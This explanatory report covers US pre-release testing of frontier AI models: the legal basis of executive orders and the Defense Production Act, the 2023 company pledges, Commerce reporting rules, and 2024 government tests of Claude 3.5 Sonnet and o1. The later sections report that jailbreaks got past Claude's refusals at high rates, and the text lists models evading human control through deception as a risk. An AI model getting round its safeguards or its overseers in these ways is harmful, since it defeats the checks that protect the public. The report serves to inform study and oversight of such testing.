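# Pre-release testing of AI models by order of the US president, and its dependence on company cooperation

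## What pre-release testing is and whom an executive order binds

Pre-release testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model examines its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before the public can use it. Testers may measure how far the model can carry a cyberattack without human help, or how easily a determined user can get past its refusals. Governments care most about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. In the United States, the industry's main point of contact for such testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Two presidents have used executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies, to get an early look at these models. Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026.

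A president can tell CAISI to test a model, but the model runs on servers that a private company controls. Before launch, nobody outside the company can use it unless the company gives them access. The instruction therefore requires CAISI only to try, and it can test the model only if the company consents or a law compels the company to cooperate.

### What a tester needs from the developer

Testers need an account that works before launch, but that access alone is of limited use. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A tester who asks the finished product for a working cyberattack and gets a refusal learns very little about whether the model could have produced the attack. Only the developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse, and switch the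 classifiers off. CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre.

Even with a model that has no safeguards, testers can try only a small fraction of the possible questions, so the results depend heavily on how skilfully they ask. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes deeper forms of access that reduce this dependence. Testers who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate its behaviour more accurately than by collecting answers one at a time. Testers who can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

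Testers also need explanations from the company. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the cause may be a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model before a user types anything. The company knows which instructions it wrote and has its own test results. OpenAI once attested to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, something METR could not otherwise have checked.

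Time also limits pre-release testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can find the obvious weaknesses but usually lack time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Testers must know the intended release date to plan their work, but the company sets that date and can move it. If testing starts early, the developer may keep changing the model, so the public version may differ from the one tested.

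Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving testers access and help. A tester who learns how to defeat a company's filters holds information that criminals would want, and the next-word probabilities that improve a test can also help an outsider work out a model's size and design. Supervising testers also takes staff away from other work. So even if the law required developers to admit testers, much would still depend on the developers' goodwill. A reluctant developer could hand over the model late, with its filters on and nobody available to answer questions, and the government would learn little.

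Without the developer's help, a government can study only what the company has already released. This may be a product with its filters in place and with limits on use that may stop testers from gathering enough answers for sound statistics. It may also be a set of published weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, retrain and inspect the model without permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and American testers had finished assessing the model by 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its hacking ability roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February.

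Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Before the weights were out, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, both government testers, produced a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI planned to run the same cyber tests on the model as on other open-weight models once it had the weights. Such testing is useful for tracking what rivals and criminals can now do, but it comes after release, and nobody can recall weights that others have copied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

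### Where an executive order gets its force

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Lawyers nonetheless accept the power as part of the office, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction written for Congress. George Washington issued what historians now count as one of the first when he asked the heads of his departments for a clear account of their affairs. To have legal effect, an order must rest either on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated.

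The president's constitutional position as head of the executive branch is usually enough to direct its agencies. The staff of a House committee wrote in 1957 that executive orders govern officials and agencies, and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2001). They added that a president has authority over individual citizens only where the Constitution or a statute grants it. If a president orders CAISI to test frontier models, the order therefore requires the centre's staff to try but doesn't require any company to give them access.

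An executive order can reach private companies if Congress has delegated a relevant power to the president. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defence, gives presidents a power over contracts and supplies. In April 2020 Trump could claim to be using that power when he directed the Secretary of Agriculture to see that meat and poultry processors stayed in operation during the pandemic.

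### The steel seizure, and an order against untested models

A president cannot get round the limit by addressing the order to an official. In the leading case, the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Harry Truman had addressed his order to his own Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer. The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 9 April 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman told Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Government lawyers relied on the president's constitutional powers taken together, including his command of the armed forces, and did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure.

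Truman lost by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. In Black's view, Truman had made law by setting his own policy and prescribing how officials were to carry it out. Black held that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for legislators, even in wartime.

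Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result but thought presidential power more flexible. He wrote that it grows or shrinks depending on the position Congress has taken, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories. To illustrate them, suppose that a president signs an order banning the release of untested models and tells the Secretary of Commerce to enforce it.

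If Congress had passed a law allowing the president to require such tests, the order would fall into Jackson's first category, in which a president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation and his power is greatest. A company that sued would carry a heavy burden. It would mostly have to argue that the whole federal government lacked the power to require the tests, perhaps because the constitutional protection of speech covers releasing a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, thought a government approval scheme would probably survive that argument.

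Congress had passed no law authorising compulsory testing by July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discussed it as something legislators might consider. The president would therefore have to rely on an older statute written for a different purpose. The Supreme Court rejected one such attempt in February 2026, after Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that lets presidents "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the word did not cover tariffs. Three of them also required "clear congressional authorization" for so large a power, with no exception for emergencies, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the justices relied on Congress's control of taxation and a testing rule is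 not a tax. Still, a president who claimed control over an industry's releases under a general phrase that no predecessor had used that way would face many of the same objections.

Jackson's second category, the "zone of twilight", covers cases where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. A government lawyer without a statute would want to place the testing order there, because Jackson expected such cases to depend more on the pressure of events than on theory. Silence from Congress has helped presidents before. Richards recounts that in 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to set aside public land after Congress had tolerated at least 252 such orders. No comparable practice exists for AI models. Black's reasoning would also give the lawyer little help, since he required a source of power in a statute or the Constitution and did not accept silence as a substitute.

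The lawyer could also borrow from the dissent. Chief Justice Fred Vinson stressed that Congress had approved the defence programmes that needed the steel, that the seizure was temporary, and that Truman had told Congress the next morning that it was free to choose another course. A president who feared that a new model could break into hospital or electricity networks might make a similar case for delaying its release by a few weeks. Jackson had anticipated the appeal to necessity. He wrote that the framers of the Constitution knew about emergencies but provided almost no special powers for them, and that they may have suspected such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

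The third category covers measures that conflict with the expressed or implied will of Congress, where the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here because Congress had set other procedures for taking over plants and Truman had used none of them. Black pointed out that in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in an emergency. The testing order would belong in this category if Congress enacted a purely voluntary scheme, or considered a compulsory one and voted it down. A bill that died in committee would be weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

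Jackson called his own grouping over-simplified, and the Supreme Court has since described a spectrum. Under any version of this framework, the imagined order looks weak without new legislation. In *Kicking the Tires*, an article from the month before Trump signed Order 14409, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded that a mandatory review regime would probably be unlawful. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) had surveyed more than a dozen existing powers to see whether they would suffice for something broader, a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and models. Their short answer was "no", although they thought several of the powers could support parts of such a system.

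### The closing clauses, and how orders end

Most executive orders end with the same few sentences of legal boilerplate, and those in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Order 14409, are typical. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so officials cannot use it to claim powers they lack under the statutes. Agencies must also act "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means with money that Congress has voted. This can matter a good deal. The Congressional Research Service observed that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for a new clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities that Trump told it to set up.

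A further clause provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company therefore could not sue under the order over how federal testers handled a model it lent them, and neither could a citizen who thought the testers had done too little. Other grounds for a lawsuit remain. Richards explains that challengers can use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies must behave, against the agency that implements an order, although the Act does not let courts directly review the president's own acts.

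An executive order remains in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the authority changes it. A successor can do that with a signature. In 1992 the first President Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, the second President Bush reinstated the policy in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. Biden signed Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Only Congress can repeal a statute, so a company deciding whether to reorganise its launches around government testing has reason to consider whether an order or a statute requires the testing.

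### Reports, tests, approvals and invitations

Public discussion of government testing often conflates several arrangements that differ in what the company hands over and in what happens if it refuses.

Under a duty to report, a company must tell the government, for example, that it is training a large model or how the model did in the company's own safety tests. Officials receive documents but may never use the model themselves, and the company can release it whenever it likes. Biden's 2023 order included such a duty.

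A duty to submit a model for testing gives officials temporary access to the model itself, but does not on its own let them stop a launch, however bad the results. If the company may not release the model until the tests are complete, though, the agency can block the release by never completing them. The imagined order, "no model may be released untested", leaves unclear whether officials would have this power.

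A rule that developers must wait for approval before release gives the government an explicit veto. Lawyers call this preclearance or licensing. Mark and Scher call it "approval regulation" and compare it with the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. An aircraft maker needs one approval for a design and another to manufacture copies of it, and a reactor builder needs a permit to construct the reactor and a licence to run it. They argue that Congress would have to pass new legislation to give an agency such powers over AI models. Trump disclaimed any approval requirement in section 3(c) of Order 14409, but the disclaimer covers only that section, and the order's closing clauses preserve whatever authority agencies already hold under other laws.

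Order 14409 contains a voluntary framework through which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners, meaning selected organisations that receive a model ahead of the public. Developers face no legal penalty for refusing. From the outside, a company that accepts looks much like one that is required to submit to tests, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers may decline. A company thinking of declining will still consider the indirect pressures that Bullock and colleagues and Ball and Frazier describe: conditions on federal contracts, export controls, bad publicity if an untested model causes harm, and possible legislation making testing compulsory.

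## The 2023 company pledges and the Biden order's reporting duty

Before Biden used any legal power over AI developers, his White House asked them for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 he brought seven companies together to announce the commitments, which carried no legal penalty for a company that later withdrew. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a policy database's copy of the official fact sheet, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

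### What the companies promised and what they left open

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments, including several on matters such as watermarks for AI-made images and privacy research. The commitment most directly about testing covers red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of a model within the document's scope. They would use "independent domain experts" and pay particular attention to assistance with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking, what a model can do with tools, self-replication, and social harms such as discrimination. They would also publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations, but could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing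 them would be irresponsible.

Government has a much smaller part in the document. The companies pledged to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In practice this meant joining a forum for common standards and engaging with governments "as appropriate". No company promised to let a federal official use a model before release, or to delay a launch because of test results.

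Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The wording also set no minimum amount of testing and no standard for an expert's independence, so a company could hire outsiders of its own choosing, give them a few days and still keep the promise as written. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Nobody specified how to compare overall power or who would judge. A developer whose strong new model trailed a rival's could reasonably conclude that the promise did not apply. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model, so the promise then covered such developers.

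### Scores for sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the companies had kept the eight commitments. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

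The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. On red-teaming the average was only 35 per cent, and six companies (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce) scored zero. Some of these do little frontier development, and Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same things of companies in very different businesses. The seven original signatories allow a fairer comparison, so the table gives their overall scores and their results on the indicators closest to pre-release testing.

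| Company | Overall score | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | Tests cover all the listed risks | Shares non-public information with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
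| Inflection | 36.7% | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only two of the 16 companies to earn the mark for sharing information with government. They earned it through separate agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, direct use of their models. The researchers found no public evidence that the pledge had led any of the other 14 signatories to disclose information privately to officials.

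A "no" in the table means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on new models but not to make their compliance with the other pledges public, and some may have briefed officials privately. The scoring was otherwise generous, because a company could earn a mark for one constructive step even if its other conduct pointed the other way. A year after the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had questioned the seven original signatories, six of which answered. As Wang and colleagues summarise her findings, she too found more evidence of red-teaming than of information sharing.

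The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already matched the pledges more closely. If so, the companies that scored well on testing might have tested anyway. The researchers suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to establish what they changed as a result.

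Model security had the lowest scores. This matters for testing because a thief who copies a model's weights can bypass the company's safeguards and use the model before its release. The average score is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 per cent in its results section, because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table.

### What section 4.2 required

Three months after the first pledges, Biden made part of them a legal duty by signing Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order calls dual-use foundation models.

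The order defined dual-use foundation models as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards to the finished product, which made sense because users often get past them.

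The companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to reduce the dangers. NIST had 270 days to prepare guidance on such testing. Until that guidance existed, a company had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

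A company that had run such tests had to disclose them, but section 4.2 did not itself order anyone to run a test. It also did not let officials use an unreleased model or delay a launch. Officials would see the results of tests that the company had chosen. If the company's testers had missed a dangerous ability, its report could be complete and honest and still omit that ability.

Other parts of the order would have helped the government do its own testing. Biden told the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. He did not require companies to submit models for evaluation with those tools, so the government would have needed a company's consent to use them on an unreleased model.

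Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Under a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who rented their machines to train large models.

### The computing thresholds

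It may be unclear whether a model is dangerous until someone has trained and tested it. Biden therefore set thresholds based on computing power, which the Commerce Department could later replace. The reporting duty applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations such as an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

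A developer can estimate its position with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words from which a model learns. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Take a model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

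6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25

This is just under the threshold, so the company would have nothing to report about the model. With 20 trillion tokens the result is different:

6 × 10^12 × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26

The model now exceeds the threshold, which is about 16.7 trillion tokens for this number of parameters. The company knows both inputs before it starts training, so it can prepare its report in time or stay below the threshold by stopping at 16 trillion. A model trained on 16 trillion tokens may be almost as capable as one trained on 17 trillion, but the calculation doesn't measure capability. Better data or methods can also make a model more dangerous without using more computing power.

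The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall short of the maximum, so they would take longer. The threshold was thus low enough for the reports to show who could train a reportable model within weeks.

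In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries, estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters (Federal Register, 2024). It added that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty mainly concerned the next generation of models. It also covered planned training, so a company could have to report a model before training it.

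### The statute behind the duty

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the legal power to demand these reports. The order did not specify a section, but Bullock and colleagues inferred from its wording that Biden was using section 705, in Title VII, and BIS later confirmed this. The reporting duty did not rely on Titles I or III, which cover priority contracts and subsidies.

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony, as he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Barack Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012. Rozman Kendler (2024), the assistant secretary responsible for the work, told Congress that it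 analysed the health of industrial sectors, and warned that the authority would expire at the end of September 2025 unless renewed.

The argument that the reporting duty fits this power starts from the text of section 705, which authorises the kind of reports Biden asked for. Bullock and colleagues point out that section 705 does not require a national emergency, although some critics had assumed it did. At most, the information must be relevant to national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The government had already surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

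Critics also objected that the Act exists to promote production, whereas safety rules restrict it. Bullock and colleagues replied that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as moulding the components. In 2018 BIS used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17 military aircraft, and more than ten pages of its report covered spending on physical and cyber security.

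BIS gave its own justification for the reporting duty in the Federal Register in 2024. It wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government had to know which companies were developing such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment. This explains the demand for reliability tests well, but it is less obviously a reason to ask whether a chatbot can help terrorists make a biological weapon. To justify that question, BIS argued that the defence industry must prepare for enemies who use such models, and that officials might need to invest in countermeasures or in better protection against theft.

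*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, made the opposing case the month Biden left office. Mehra accepted that section 705 is broadly worded and that Biden had "plausibly" drawn his authority from it. But the president may collect information only to enforce or administer the Act, which Mehra read as a law for securing the supply of critical goods. Earlier presidents had used it for minerals, vaccines and ventilators. Mehra argued that AI was not in short supply and that the information looked more useful for designing future regulation than for aiding production.

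Mehra thought a court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find very large powers in general statutory language. Mehra also proposed the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that Bill Clinton issued under a broadly worded law on government purchasing. The judges wanted a clear connection between the order and the statute's purposes, not just a generally beneficial result.

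Parts of this argument are weaker than others. Mehra cites passages on bias, content labels and lost jobs to show that Biden was pursuing aims unrelated to defence, but these come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and its interim list of tests includes biological weapons and hacking. The lack of a shortage also matters less than Mehra suggests, since the power to study an industry's capabilities does not depend on a shortage. And section 705 explicitly mentions what Biden demanded, whereas the statute behind Trump's tariffs did not mention tariffs.

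The objection to a permanent duty is stronger, and even defenders of the order acknowledged it. Bullock and colleagues noted that earlier surveys had covered an industry at one moment, while Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. They also noted that in 1992 the first President Bush had objected to collecting such data in peacetime because it would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark does not bind a court, but it shows how unusual Biden's use of the power was. A single survey probably had a firm legal basis. Indefinite quarterly reporting would have been easier to challenge, but still much easier to defend than a rule requiring approval before release, which nothing in the wording of section 705 supports.

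The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Mehra thought Trump could lawfully use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security weaknesses, as long as he identified specific foreign threats and tied the demand to concrete defence needs. They therefore disagreed mostly about how closely a president must connect his questions to defence, and much less about whether the Act can apply to AI developers.

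### What the companies reported

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. On the same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that the survey required companies to report "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety data, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Her remarks suggest a much wider requirement than the order's, which covered only models above the computing threshold. Three days later, the White House announced that it had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, including safety test results, as Norman-Diamond (2024) reported for Fox News.

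At least some companies answered. In its September 2024 notice, BIS referred to companies that had "completed the survey" and excused them from resubmitting the same information. It did not publish their names or number, or anything they told it about their tests. Bullock and colleagues had found almost nothing public about the requirements by July 2024 beyond the order itself. Since hardly any model then exceeded the threshold, the answers may have dealt largely with plans, security and earlier models, but no published document shows whether they did.

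The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described only one collection of information under section 4.2 of Biden's order, which its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls a "pilot survey". The continuous reporting that Biden had ordered needed a regulation, which BIS proposed on 9 September 2024, more than ten months after he signed the order.

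### The proposed rule and the end of the order

Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would get 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with no further activity would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year.

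The timetable would have given officials early notice of training, but not necessarily of test results. Suppose a company notified BIS of a training run on 15 April, answered BIS's questions in May, tested the model in early June and released it on 20 June. Its next notification would be due on 15 July. BIS would then send new questions, and the company could take another 30 days to reply. Officials might not read the test results until August, about two months after the public had started using the model, because the proposal did not require the company to delay release for their review.

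BIS changed some of the order's terms. It raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. It also applied the threshold to a training run, while Biden had applied it to the model. This left unclear how BIS would treat a company that trained one model in several stages. BIS added a fourth topic, covering other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security, and attributed it to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, which lists only three topics. The addition would have let officials ask nearly anything about a forthcoming model, though they would still have received only written answers.

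The penalties were small for companies of this size. Wilfully failing to answer a survey carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The article expressed doubt that the rule would have "significant bite". The threat of prison might concern an executive more than the fine would the company.

BIS took comments until 11 October. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter and worried about the burden on start-ups. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the rule as an abuse of the DPA. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked BIS to extend the reporting. It also wanted a confidential channel for company employees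 and a register of chips to track large concentrations of hardware.

The law firm Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months, but none appeared. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and FR Tracker's page of the same title (2024) shows only the proposal. Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, as he had promised during his campaign.

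No court had ruled on the reporting duty by then. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups had questioned its legality, but Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit in July 2024. The companies best placed to sue had little reason to, because they were few and rich, the survey cost them little, the law kept their answers confidential, and several had already promised to publish much of the same information. The advocacy groups that objected most strongly did not have to report anything, so they would have struggled to show a court that the duty harmed them. After Trump rescinded the order, there was no continuing duty to challenge.

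The rescission removed Biden's instruction but did not repeal section 705 or cancel Obama's 2012 delegation. While the Act remained in force, the Commerce Department could still survey AI companies if a president wanted it to. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 pledges also survived, because they had never depended on the order. The answers to the January 2024 survey stay confidential under section 705(d) unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence.

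## Government testing by agreement, 2024 to May 2026

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside NIST after Biden signed his order. The institute got access to models by requesting it, while the order's reporting duty gave officials no such access. Eleven days after the announcement, BIS, a different office of the department, proposed its permanent reporting rule.

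### The August 2024 agreements

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of how two parties intend to work together. Courts usually don't enforce such documents. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The companies also agreed to joint research on measuring dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the AI Security Institute).

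NIST announced no minimum testing period and no rule for deciding which models were major. It also claimed no power to delay a launch. If testers found something alarming, they could tell the company, which would then decide what to do.

Both companies had promised external red-teaming in the 2023 pledges, and government testers were an obvious way to provide it. The companies may also have been thinking about legislation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. A developer that opposed compulsory rules had good reason to show that voluntary testing could work.

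### Two joint tests in late 2024

The American and British institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published the results four weeks later. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December, and again published the results after release, on 18 December.

The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes the testing procedure. Staff ran a practice set of tasks, used the results to find and fix faults in their set-up, and then ran the full set. For hacking and programming tasks, they ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it the task and a list of tools, carried out the command it proposed on an isolated computer, and sent back the result. This repeated until the model succeeded or reached its step limit. The institutes gave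 the same tasks to models already on the market to see how much the new one added to what was already available.

The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest-scoring comparison model in that test.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
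|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The 40 American challenges came from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden string of text. In the o1 test, each model had ten attempts at every challenge and got credit if any attempt succeeded. Scoring this way is a sensible measure of danger, because a real attacker can also try again. When scores were averaged over single attempts, o1's fell to 35 per cent and the best rival's to 30 per cent.

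Forty challenges is a small sample. Claude solved 13 and its best rival 14, so a single challenge separated them. The institutes expressed this uncertainty as a standard error, which for Claude's score is roughly:

√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074

A different selection of 40 challenges could thus easily have moved the score by seven percentage points. The four-challenge lead that o1 held over the best comparison model looks almost as fragile. But o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. This is better evidence of a real, if narrow, gain than the percentages alone.

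Other o1 figures are harder to interpret. On the British apprentice-level tasks, the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives o1 a score of 46 per cent, equal to its best rival's, while NIST's summary gives the 36 per cent shown in the table. OpenAI had also supplied an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. These problems could explain the weak software engineering score. The early version also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, and the o1 exercise did not include a test of safeguards.

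In biology, the US institute gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biological findings for either model.

The institutes' clearest result was that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, worked on Claude. US testers graded its answers to harmful requests from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). When they asked directly, 98 per cent of the answers scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. UK testers reused a jailbreak they had written for the previous version of Claude. It worked on 77.8 per cent of one set of harmful questions at the first attempt, and on 97.8 per cent within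 five attempts.

Anthropic still released the model, and the agreement gave the institutes no say in that decision. They might not have objected anyway, because other public models had similar weaknesses, Claude's hacking skills were close to those of its rivals, and developers have further defences that the institutes did not test. Both technical reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The testers had limited time with each model and expected users to find more ways to improve its performance and, in Claude's case, to defeat its safeguards.

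### Flaws found and repaired in 2025

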